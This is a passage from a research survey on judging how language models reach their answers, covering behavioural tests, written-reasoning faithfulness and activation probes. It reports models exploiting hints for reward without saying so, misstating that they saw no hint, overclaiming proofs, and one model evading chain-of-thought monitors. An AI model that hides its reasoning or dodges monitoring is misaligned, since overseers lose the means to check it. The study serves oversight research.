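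The difference also showed up in the models' weights. A model's training error can be pictured as a landscape where each point is a possible setting of the weights and the valleys are where the error is low. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work by Juneja and colleagues, who found that the models that did relatively well on the word-overlap items were in a different valley from the rest. The HANS scores therefore reflected a difference in what the models had learned that their MNLI scores did not show.

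### Altered rules and unanswerable questions

HANS tests for one suspected shortcut. Researchers can test more broadly for memorised answers or habits by changing a familiar rule and keeping the rest of the task the same. Wu and colleagues did this for a range of tasks in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), and called the changed versions counterfactual. The journalist Ananya, in *AI’s understanding and reasoning skills can’t be assessed by current tests*, gives the example of asking GPT-4 to add 27 and 62 in base 9, where the digits run from 0 to 8 and the answer is 100. GPT-4 did better than chance in base 9, but far better in ordinary base 10.

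Wrong answers in such a test can show which strategy the model used. A model that ignores the instruction and adds in base 10 will answer 89, which can't be a base-9 number because it contains a 9. But the same model will get 21 + 34 right, since the answer is 55 in both bases. For randomly chosen pairs of two-digit base-9 numbers, about 24% of the sums are the same in base 10. Those items don't distinguish the two strategies, so an evaluator should leave them out or score them separately.

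A model that answers correctly in base 9, on items where base 10 gives a different answer, can't be relying only on stored base-10 answers. A drop in accuracy from base 10 to base 9 is harder to interpret, because the model may lack a general method for addition, or it may have one and make more mistakes under unfamiliar conditions. The dispute over letter strings with scrambled alphabets raises the same question. Wu and colleagues also asked simpler questions to check that the models had understood the changed rule. They concluded that the models had some general skill but often also relied on procedures specific to the usual version of a task. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the result doesn't show how large the gap is in current models.

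Another approach is to remove the information a proper solution needs. The Winograd Schema Challenge asks what a pronoun refers to. In one item, a tree crashes through a roof and somebody has to get "it" removed or repaired. A model could pick the right answer because people write about repairing roofs more often than about repairing trees. As Ananya recounts, Elazar and colleagues (2021) tested the model RoBERTa on nonsensical versions of such sentences, which people would not be expected to answer correctly. It still chose the expected answer at least 60% of the time, when guessing would give at most 50%.

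Some association between the words must have helped RoBERTa, even if nobody can say which one. The test has an advantage over HANS because researchers don't have to name the shortcut in advance. But it can't establish how RoBERTa answered the original questions, because a model might understand the sensible sentences and fall back on word associations only when a sentence makes no sense.

Researchers can also reword a question without changing its meaning. Arakelyan and colleagues paraphrased the second sentence in pairs that six language models had classified correctly. On material outside their training data, the models changed up to 58% of their decisions, so something other than meaning affected the answers. Some of these changes may come from using only correctly classified pairs, because a model that guessed some of the original answers correctly will get some of the paraphrases wrong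 even if the new wording makes no difference.

### Errors that a strategy predicts

Scientists who study animals have long had the same difficulty, which Taylor and colleagues (2022) call a many-to-one problem because several cognitive processes can produce the same behaviour. In *The signature-testing approach to mapping biological and artificial intelligences*, they recommend paying less attention to whether an animal or machine solves a problem and more to signatures, the patterns of errors, biases and limits that a particular process would produce.

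For example, suppose an animal reliably chooses the larger of two piles of food. It might count the items or estimate the amounts. An animal that estimates should find 8 against 16 about as easy as 16 against 32, because the ratio is the same, but it should find 15 against 16 very hard. An animal that counts should have little more trouble with 15 against 16 than with 8 against 16. Two animals with the same overall success rate could therefore differ in which pairs they get wrong, and that difference would be evidence about how each one chooses.

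The HANS results can be read the same way. The crowd workers made about as many mistakes on "yes" pairs as on "no" pairs, while nearly all of the models' mistakes were on "no" pairs. This difference is better evidence that the models and the workers used different strategies than the gap in accuracy is, because that gap could have many causes.

In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy, Yao and colleagues argued that the way language models learn should leave signatures in their behaviour. A model trained to predict text should be better at producing probable text, even in tasks where probability is irrelevant. In one task, models had to decode messages in which each letter had been shifted a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The rule works equally well for any message, so a system that only applied it should do about as well on odd sentences as on ordinary ones. GPT-4 decoded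 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable one.

This is good evidence that the probability of the answer affected how GPT-4 decoded the messages. The researchers predicted the direction of the effect from a theory, which makes their explanation more convincing than one found afterwards. But GPT-4 can't have relied on probability alone, since it got 13% of the improbable answers right, and a system that only guessed plausible sentences would get almost none. It may have applied the rule unreliably and then shifted towards likely words. People also overlook misprints in familiar phrases, so a system that mostly follows the rule might show the same effect.

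In 2024 the researchers repeated the tests on OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model. It did much better than earlier models, especially on rare variants of common tasks, but it was still more accurate, and wrote less reasoning, when the answer was probable. The length of the reasoning can reveal an effect of probability even where accuracy is close to 100%. *Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests* (Cherep, Singh and Maes, 2026) cites both studies as evidence that language models use probabilistic reasoning in deterministic settings.

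### Asking for the rule as well as the answer

A more direct approach is to ask the model which rule it used. ConceptARC is a benchmark of coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The 480 items cover 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) reports early scores of 91% for people and 25% for GPT-4.

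In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested three reasoning models of that year on ConceptARC. The models received the grids either as images or as text, with a number for each colour, and had to return the finished grid and state the rule in words. The researchers then classified each rule as intended if it captured the concept the puzzle is about, unintended if it fit the examples in some other way, or incorrect if it didn't fit them.

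In one puzzle, the solver has to pick out the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4's stated rule was to find the numbers that occur least often and return the second smallest. This rule fitted the examples and happened to give the right grid, although it has nothing to do with the middle. An evaluator who checked only the grid would have credited the model with using the concept.

With text grids, medium reasoning effort and access to Python, o3 gave an unintended or incorrect rule for 27% of its right answers. The figure for people was about 7%, or 9% excluding rules too unclear to classify. This table shows how often each model produced the right grid and how often it stated the intended rule. For text grids, the rule figures combine percentages that Beger and colleagues report separately for right and wrong grids.

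| Model | Right grid (text) | Intended rule (text) | Right grid (images) | Intended rule (images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 57% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 46% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 57% | 6.9% | 14.4% |

When the puzzles were given as text, o3 solved 20 percentage points more of them than Claude but stated the intended rule no more often. Claude often found the intended rule and then failed to apply it, while o3 often succeeded with a different rule. When the puzzles were given as images, o3, Claude and Gemini all stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid. Many of the wrong grids came from misreading the image, which happened in about half of o3's attempts and more than three quarters of Gemini's. The score therefore overstated o3's grasp of the concepts with text and understated it with images.

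People produced the right grid on 73% of first attempts, slightly less often than o3 did when given the grids as text. But people saw pictures, and nobody has tested whether they would find number-based shortcuts if given text. Classifying the rules also requires judgement, although four annotators who classified the same rules agreed 85% of the time on average. And a solver who doesn't share the designers' idea of what is simple may have no reason to reject an unintended rule that fits all the examples.

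A stated rule is only indirect evidence of the strategy. The model's answer grid matched its stated rule in over 90% of the cases the researchers examined, but a model could state a rule that fits its answer without having used that rule. When the researchers ran the models three times on 48 items, the stated rule fell into the same group all three times for only about 55% of items. So a model such as o3 may not use the same strategy each time it attempts a given puzzle.

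Using more test grids makes it harder for an unintended rule to succeed by luck. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles, each with ten test grids instead of three, and ran several recent open models on them. The best model got 63.5% of the grids right, but every model solved all ten grids on fewer than 24% of the puzzles.

If a model got either all ten grids of a puzzle right or none, the share of puzzles with all ten right would also be 63.5%. If each grid were an independent trial with a 63.5% chance of success, that share would be about 1% (0.635¹⁰). The actual share is between these extremes, so the best model often solved some grids of a puzzle and failed others. It could have used an unintended rule that works only sometimes, but careless mistakes could also explain part of the pattern. A model that knows every rule and gets each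 grid right 95% of the time would get all ten right on only about 60% of puzzles.

### Explaining a concept and using it

A person who can explain that the first and third lines of a verse rhyme can usually also recognise such a verse and write one. Teachers rely on this when they test understanding with a few questions. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis and colleagues (2025) argue that the same inference may fail for a language model. They call the questions that normally reveal understanding "keystone" questions. A model that answers these correctly without grasping the concept has what they call Potemkin understanding, named after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

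They argue that a short exam works if people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways and the questions catch all of them. A model might misunderstand the concept in a way that no person would, so the same exam could miss the mistake. To look for such cases, they test whether models that can define a concept can also use it to classify examples, produce new ones under given conditions and edit existing ones.

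Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, applied this design to 400 puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, the benchmark on which ConceptARC was modelled. Besides solving the puzzle in the usual way, a model had to do five things with its rule:

- write a program that carries it out
- decide which of five pairs of grids follow it
- make up a new pair that follows it
- repair a pair that breaks it
- work backwards from a finished grid to a possible starting grid

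Five leading models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, solved 63% to 89% of the puzzles on the usual test. They passed all five other tests on only 21% to 58% of the puzzles, a drop of 25 to 52 percentage points. The model that scored lowest on the usual test did not score lowest on the five together. On 50 new handmade puzzles, the models passed all five tests only 1% to 8% of the time.

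One objection is that passing five tests is harder than passing one, even for a model that understands the rule. A model with a 90% chance of passing each test would pass all five only 59% of the time (0.9⁵) if its mistakes were independent. Beger, Yi and Mitchell acknowledge this and report each result alongside the rate that independent mistakes would produce. They also found that models often contradicted a rule for which they had written a correct program. This is stronger evidence of inconsistency than the overall drop, because it excludes puzzles on which the model never found the rule.

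Even so, the model did each test in a new conversation, where it couldn't see its earlier program and had to infer the rule again. GPT-5.4 passed all five tests on 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 puzzles were in both groups. If the two groups were unrelated, they would share about 87. So the model's success depends largely on the puzzle, but some of its failures are probably occasional mistakes.

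Another objection is that each way of using a rule also requires other abilities. Working backwards can be much harder than working forwards, and writing a rhyme requires knowing how words sound as well as knowing the rhyme scheme. People also break rules they can explain, such as rules of grammar or chess, so failing to apply a rule one can explain isn't unique to machines. To show that models fail in a way people don't, researchers need human results on the same tests. Beger, Yi and Mitchell checked only that at least one colleague could solve each of their new puzzles in the usual way.

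These objections limit what a failure shows. Success on all five tests is easier to interpret, because it is hard to explain unless the model has a rule it can use in several ways. For example, a trick for producing the right grid would rarely help the model repair a faulty pair.

### What finite behaviour leaves open

Cherep, Singh and Maes want researchers to routinely use behavioural tests on AI agents. In their example, two agents fix a bug. One adds special cases for the tested inputs while the other repairs the underlying fault, and both pass the tests. Formally, the two strategies get the same value on a metric M but differ in a property φ, such as robustness, so M does not identify φ. A behavioural test should give different results whenever φ differs. For the bug fix, researchers could examine the size and structure of the code changes.

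Cherep, Singh and Maes argue that even if only results matter, knowing the process is often the best way to predict results under new conditions. For example, they describe simulated walking robots controlled either by learned programs or by simple repeating signals that ignore the sensors. The two methods are competitive on standard benchmarks, but when the sensors become noisy, the learned programs do much worse and the simple signals keep working.

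However, no finite test can distinguish every possible pair of strategies. Suppose a task has 40 possible yes-or-no questions and researchers have asked a model 30 of them. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations of answers to the other ten, and for each combination there is a strategy that also fits the 30 answers the model has given. Most real tasks have too many possible inputs to test them all. Researchers can reasonably dismiss most of the possible strategies as far-fetched, but they do so using background knowledge, not the test results.

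Even testing every input would not reveal the computation, because the stored table of sums can give the same answers as addition. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about neural networks. The philosopher Ned Block imagined an extreme case, a machine that finds every reply in a giant table. Response times and the amount of written reasoning can narrow the possibilities, since looking up an answer shouldn't take longer for a longer sum, but two strategies can give the same results on those measures too.

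Researchers can only compare the strategies they have thought of, which is a bigger problem in practice. In the invented example at the start, a correct answer made the odds nine to one in favour of A over B. If an unlisted strategy C would also get the item right 90% of the time, the answer favours C over B just as strongly and leaves the odds between A and C unchanged. Adding more items of the same kind won't help. The 1,000 sentence pairs from one HANS template are excellent evidence of how a model handles that template, but they all fail to rule out the same alternative strategies.

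The evaluator's list of strategies may also group problems differently from the model. Mondorf and colleagues found that, in the models they studied, activations grouped puzzles mainly by the operation involved, such as recolouring or moving an object, and much less by the concepts that ConceptARC tests. So a model could reliably solve "inside and outside" puzzles without treating them as one kind of problem, and its answers alone might never reveal this.

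## Does written reasoning show how a model reached its answer?

Many language models now write out some reasoning before they answer. Reading it seems to let an evaluator learn things that behavioural tests can't show, such as whether a model analysed the grammar or only compared the words.

People use a model's written reasoning, called its chain of thought, in two ways. They can check whether each step follows from the ones before, or they can treat the text as a record of the computation that produced the answer. The steps can be valid without being an accurate record. For example, a model that has memorised the answer to a problem might still write a valid derivation of it.

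In *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, Cui, Jiang and colleagues match the steps a GPT model writes with cognitive operations such as recalling a fact or breaking a goal into parts. This treats the text as a record of how the model reached its answer. Many researchers make a similar assumption. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that built chains of thought into a model or dataset also treated them as a way to make the model interpretable.

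### Grading proofs

A benchmark that checks only the final number gives full marks to a right answer reached by bad reasoning. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues therefore graded complete proofs in *Proof or Bluff?* (2025). They gave 11 reasoning models the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) and ran each model four times. Two experts graded each proof out of seven points.

The leading models of the time did about as well as top human competitors in contests with numerical answers. On the proofs, the best model averaged 12.6 points out of 42, or 30%, and seven of the eleven models scored under 5%. The models often noticed a pattern in small cases and asserted that it always held, which can produce the right number without proving it. They also almost always presented their attempts as complete solutions.

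Petrov and colleagues concluded that language models were still far from rigorous olympiad-level reasoning. That is no longer true of the best ones. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), from some of the same researchers, reports these results:

| Model | Problems with a final answer | USAMO 2026 proofs | Did not claim to prove a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 98.2% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.3% | 95.2% | 37.7% |
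| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.8% | 74.4% | 16.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.3% | 47.0% | 4.5% |

Gemini did slightly better than GPT-5.4 on final answers but 21 points worse on proofs, so neither score can substitute for the other. Six problems are too few to rank models reliably, as the researchers warn. For the last column, they altered statements from the abstracts of new mathematics papers to make them false, then asked the models to prove them. GPT-5.4 wrote nearly perfect olympiad proofs but claimed to prove 62% of the false statements, so someone still has to check its proofs, even when they look convincing.

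Models also did well at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. Official graders gave a system based on Nvidia's Nemotron models 30 points out of 42, one more than it needed for a gold medal, according to *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026). *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 solved all six problems. That grading was unofficial, and a proof that left any essential step unproved received no points.

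Expert graders are scarce, so researchers would like models to do the grading. In 2025, some model graders inflated scores by a factor of up to 22. On the USAMO 2026 proofs, a jury of three models came within a point of the human-checked scores in the table, although Gemini alone gave Claude's proofs 66.1% instead of 47.0%. At the International Olympiad, model graders credited two of the Nemotron system's proofs that the official graders gave one point each. The system had searched for proofs that its own model-based verifier would accept, which may favour the kinds of mistake that model graders miss.

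A valid proof for a new problem is strong evidence of mathematical competence, because a lucky guess at the answer would earn few points. It is much weaker evidence of how the model found the proof, since a finished proof can omit much of the work behind it. Petrov and colleagues removed the models' preliminary reasoning before grading. The Nemotron system generated about 707 million tokens to find its six proofs. Mathematicians also leave failed attempts out of what they publish.

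### Adding a hint

A chain of thought is faithful if it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction", a definition that *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) takes from Jacovi and Goldberg. Comparing the text with the process directly would require already knowing the process, so researchers test for particular ways in which a text can be unfaithful.

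In one test, researchers ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint towards a different answer, such as a remark that a professor favours C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, although any small change to the prompt would cause a few switches. The faithfulness rate is the share of switched answers for which the model's written reasoning acknowledges the hint's influence.

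Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023 in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they used cues such as a pattern in the positions of the right answers. The cues systematically changed the models' answers, but the written explanations never mentioned them.

Those models had no special training in written reasoning. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues used six kinds of hint to test two models that had such training. According to Young, when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so the models were not omitting hints just to be brief. In a separate experiment, models learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward,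 and they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the test on 12 open models, using 498 questions from MMLU (exam questions) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions). The rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did.

The rates depend partly on what counts as an acknowledgment. When Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 switched answers, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. The rates also depend on the type of hint. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A single fixed number therefore makes little sense as a measure of a model's faithfulness.

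Reasoning models usually write a long preliminary text and then a short answer for the user, and people who see only the answer may miss mentions of a hint. Young found words related to the hint in about 87.5% of the preliminary texts but only 28.6% of the answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a companion study, distinguishes this kind of acknowledgment from faithfulness, since a model can mention a hint without saying that it relied on it.

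### Is an unmentioned hint a sign of unfaithfulness?

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that the hint test treats incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A network's computation is spread over many activations, so any readable account has to leave most of it out. An explanation could omit the hint and still accurately describe other parts of the process.

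Researchers ran the hint test on three small models, and the test classified at least 80% of the reasoning texts as unfaithful. They then replaced those texts with three dots. In many settings this changed more than 20% of the answers, so some of the texts classified as unfaithful were affecting the outcome. In another experiment, they had each model write many reasoning texts for the same question. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 texts mentioned the hint reached about 90% for one model but stayed below 50% for the other two.

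The 90% figure supports their view less than it seems to. If each text independently had a 13.4% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 would mention it about 90% of the time (1 − 0.866¹⁶ ≈ 0.9), but an evaluator who read only one text would usually find no mention of it. Extra texts also made little difference when the hint was hidden in metadata or in a pattern of black squares.

Zaman and Srivastava's strongest evidence is their finding that written reasoning can carry part of a hint's influence on the answer without mentioning the hint. They used causal mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step, in this case the written reasoning. In principle, researchers can separate this influence from the hint's direct effect by giving a model the reasoning it wrote with the hint, but removing the hint from the question. If the answer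 still shifts towards the hinted option, the text carries some of the influence.

*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes how this could happen. Writing an argument involves many small choices, such as which fact to bring up or which calculation to recheck. A hint can tilt each choice slightly towards one answer while every step still looks plausible. The written steps then do lead to the answer, but a reader would not learn why the model took those steps and not others.

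Written reasoning can contain false statements as well as omissions. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) mentions cases where a hint in the question affected a model's answer, but the model wrote that it had seen no hint.

### Changing the text

Researchers can also alter the written reasoning without changing the question. Lanham and colleagues did this with a 175-billion-parameter model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In one question, 30% of a population own a television, 24% of those people own at least four, and the model has to calculate what share of the population owns at least four. In its written reasoning, the model correctly multiplied 0.24 by 0.3 to get 7.2%. The researchers then changed 24% to 20% in that reasoning and let the model continue. It calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%, so the written number clearly affected the answer in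 this case.

They also cut the written reasoning off after each sentence and asked the model to answer immediately. On three sets of fairly easy science questions, having the full reasoning instead of none changed the answer less than 10% of the time. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, it changed the answer more than 60% of the time and raised accuracy from 28% to 43%. On LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, cutting the reasoning short changed the answer fairly often, but the full reasoning raised accuracy by only about one percentage point, so written reasoning can affect answers without improving them much.

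Two further tests checked whether the written reasoning helped the model in ways unrelated to its plain meaning. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots did not improve accuracy, so the extra computation from producing more tokens could not alone explain the benefit. Rewording the reasoning left performance about the same, which is evidence against the model hiding information in its choice of words. These results are from 2023 and may not hold for newer models trained much more on written reasoning.

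If a model's answer stays the same when its written reasoning is cut, that reasoning may still describe how the model reached the answer. The model might do an easy sum in its activations and then describe the same steps in writing. It might also describe steps it never took, such as the schoolbook method for a sum it solved another way. Cutting the text can't distinguish these cases, because the answer stays the same in both.

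This also complicates the finding by Lanham and colleagues that larger models produced less faithful reasoning on most tasks. A larger model can answer more questions without the written reasoning, so cutting that text changes fewer of its answers, even if the text describes its reasoning accurately. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) also pointed out that the finding came from a single family of models.

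### When a model needs the text

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue that on hard enough tasks the written reasoning must carry part of the computation. A Transformer can send a result from a late layer back to an early one only by writing a token and reading it as input. So any long enough chain of steps, each depending on the one before, has to pass through the text.

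Suppose a model has 80 layers and each layer can complete one step. A calculation with 1,000 dependent steps would need at least 13 passes through the network and would have to pass its intermediate results through at least 12 written tokens. That is a small part of a text that may run to thousands of tokens, and we can't tell from this argument which tokens carry the results or whether people can understand them. Korbak and colleagues expect them to be readable by default because models learn from human language, but that expectation rests on how models are currently trained, and the network's design doesn't guarantee it.

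Needing to reason in writing is different from tending to do so when it isn't necessary. This distinction helps explain why tests of faithfulness give such different results. A model can follow a professor's hint in a single pass, so it doesn't need to write the hint down. A multi-step algebra problem is more likely to require written reasoning.

*Reasoning Theater* (2026) compared how early two methods could identify a model's final answer. One read only the text, while the other used a probe on the activations or made the model answer immediately. The gap between them measures how much of the written reasoning is for show. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap was 0.417 on MMLU, where most questions depend on recall, and only 0.012 on the harder GPQA Diamond. On GPQA Diamond, therefore, the answer emerged in the text at about the same rate as in the activations.

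Other results show that a model can reach a decision before it writes out its reasoning. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could sometimes predict from a model's activations, before it had written any reasoning, whether it would use a tool. When they altered the activations to reverse the decision, the model often wrote a justification for the new choice. But deciding whether to use a tool may take only a few steps, so these results are compatible with the argument from necessity.

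*Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) is harder to dismiss because it includes difficult benchmarks. On average, about 32% to 67% of the reasoning tokens came after the predicted answer had stopped changing. The earlier tokens may still have been needed to find the answer, and some of the later ones may have been checks. Even so, a reader can't assume that every paragraph of a model's long written reasoning contributed to its answer.

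### Monitorability and GPT-6 Astra

Written reasoning can be useful even if it is an incomplete account of how a model reached its answer. Monitorability is the degree to which a reader, often another model, can use the text to detect things such as cheating or an intention to deceive. METR's experiments in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) suggest that the text might contain enough information for developers to monitor models in practice. METR recommends thinking of it as a scratchpad that a model uses for memory and planning, not as a story about the model's own reasoning.

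In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol's. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI found no evidence of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text, and suggested that the risk may largely be confined to tasks that need less reasoning. It also said that Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall than Sol, and that most of the worrying results came from tests in which Astra had instructions to evade monitoring.

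Changes in model design could also weaken the argument from necessity. Astra reportedly uses a looped Transformer, which sends activations through the same layers more than once before producing a token. If the 80-layer model above went through its layers four times per token, its 1,000-step calculation would need only three intermediate tokens instead of 12. Safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the technique so far that people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all.

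### Using the text as evidence

An evaluator can learn more when written reasoning mentions an influence than when it doesn't. Suppose a hint determines 30% of a model's answers, and the model's reasoning mentions the hint in 39% of those cases and never mentions a hint the model didn't use. If the reasoning doesn't mention the hint, the chance that the hint determined the answer falls only from 30% to about 21%. If the reasoning mentioned the hint in 89.9% of those cases instead, the chance would fall to about 4%. Evaluators seldom know how often a model's reasoning mentions the influence that concerns them, because researchers measure this rate with hints they planted.

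A model's written reasoning is also a good source of hypotheses about how it reached its answer. If a model writes that it found the middle colour of a grid by picking the second-rarest number, the evaluator can build a grid where that rule gives the wrong colour. The evaluator might not have thought of that rule without the text, but still needs the model's behaviour to confirm that the model uses it.

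To test whether a model uses the numbers in its written calculation, an evaluator can change one intermediate number, predict the new answer, and then let the model continue. If the answer changes as predicted over many problems, the model is using the written numbers in roughly the way the text describes. If the answer stays the same, the model may still have the original result in its activations, or it may have detected and corrected the error. Even when every prediction is correct, the text doesn't show how the network got from "0.24 × 0.3" to "7.2%", because that computation happens in the activations between one token and the next.

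## What can be read from a model's internal activations?

A model computes a huge number of unlabeled activations between reading "0.24 × 0.3" and writing "7.2%". Researchers can interpret them by looking for patterns that correlate with something they already understand, such as the grammar of the sentence the model is reading.

### Training a probe

The word "walk" is a verb in "we walk home" and a noun in "a long walk". To find out whether a model's activations reflect the difference, a researcher runs the model on sentences in which people have marked every word's part of speech, and saves the activations at each word in one layer. She then trains a probe to predict the part of speech from these activations, without changing the model's weights, and tests the probe on new sentences.

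The simplest kind of probe is linear:

P(label) = softmax(Ah + b)

Here h is the list of activations for one word, and training sets the numbers in A and b. For each label, the probe multiplies the activations by that label's row of weights in A, adds up the results, and adds the label's number in b to get a score. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. If "verb" scores 3, "noun" scores 1 and there are no other labels, the probability of "verb" is e³/(e³ + e¹) ≈ 88%.

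Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained a linear probe to distinguish 45 parts of speech using activations from ELMo, a language model that predates most Transformers. The probe labeled 97.2% of words correctly.

### Did the probe learn the task itself?

The probe was trained on almost 40,000 labelled sentences, so it may not have needed ELMo's activations to encode any grammar. As *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) explains, it could have identified each word from the activations and learned its usual label, for example that "walk" is usually a verb. If a model's activations preserve the whole input, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them.

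Hewitt and Liang responded by giving the probe a second task that ELMo can't have learned. In this control task, every word in the vocabulary gets a random part of speech and keeps it in every sentence, so "walk" might always count as a preposition. A probe can do well only by memorising the label for each word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

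| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes were about equally accurate on the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units was also very good at memorising random labels. Its 97.3% accuracy is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's 97.2%. It could have memorised the real labels too, though this result doesn't prove that it did.

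A linear probe can also miss information that the activations contain. Hewitt and Liang tested probes on the harder task of finding which word each word in a sentence grammatically depends on. Small neural networks were the most accurate probes, even after every probe had been adjusted to be more selective. Hewitt and Liang concluded that the simplest probes cannot extract some of ELMo's information about sentence structure.

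Selectivity can also change how researchers compare layers. This table shows results for linear probes on three sets of activations. The first set comes from an untrained network given ELMo's representations of individual words.

| Activations | Accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 31.4 |

A probe identifies parts of speech only slightly more accurately from ELMo's second layer than from an untrained network, which has learned nothing from context. Hewitt and Liang suggest that this small difference is a poor measure of how much information each contains about parts of speech, because the probe on the untrained network relied heavily on the identity of each word. Word identity is harder to recover from ELMo's second layer, so a probe there has to use something closer to the part of speech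 itself.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions an assumption behind control tasks, that a probe's success on random labels must come entirely from the probe. It describes a probe that got 74.48% on random labels, which would make it the least selective of those compared, although another test had suggested the opposite. The labels are random, but each one depends on the word, and the model's activations contain information about which word it is. A low selectivity score can therefore come from the activations as well as from the probe.

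The control also has to rule out the particular shortcut a probe might use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted whether copying an activation from a written chain of thought into another run would lead to success. Activations from early in the chain worked more often, so a probe could do well from position alone. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. All 50 of the main probes beat their controls, by an average AUC of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so they must have picked up something besides position.

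### Answers a model ranks correctly but doesn't give

If a probe can pick out the right answer to a question that the model gets wrong, the model's score may understate what it has learned. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) looked for such hidden knowledge in three open models with about 8 billion parameters each. It used about 1,700 questions on who married a person, who wrote a book, which company made a product and which record label released a musician's work.

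They define knowledge by ranking. Given a way to score possible answers, a model's knowledge of a fact is the share of pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer, in which the right answer scores higher. The definition works for any scoring method, so they could compare three external methods, which use only the model's output probabilities, with an internal one:

- the probability of the model writing the answer
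- the same probability adjusted for the answer's length
- the probability that the model says "True" when asked whether the answer is correct
- a linear probe, trained to tell right answers from wrong ones using the activations for a question and answer

The researchers had each model answer every question 1,000 times to get wrong answers that were hard to reject, and added the correct answer if the model never gave it. Here are Gemma 2 9B's scores for the question of which company produces the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine.

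| Answer | Right? | Probability of writing it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |

Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. The probability of writing the answer ranks the right one higher in three pairs, the probability of "True" does so in five, and the probe does so in all eight. By this definition, the model knows the fact perfectly according to the probe, even though the probe gives "Volvo" only an 8% chance of being right. The definition only requires right answers to score higher than wrong ones, which is less than most people mean by "knows".

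The probe did better than every external method for all three models and all four kinds of question. Its lead over the best external method averaged 40% in relative terms (for example, 70% of pairs instead of 50%). The lead was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. Asking the model whether an answer was true always worked better than the other external methods, so a model can identify some correct answers that it fails to write.

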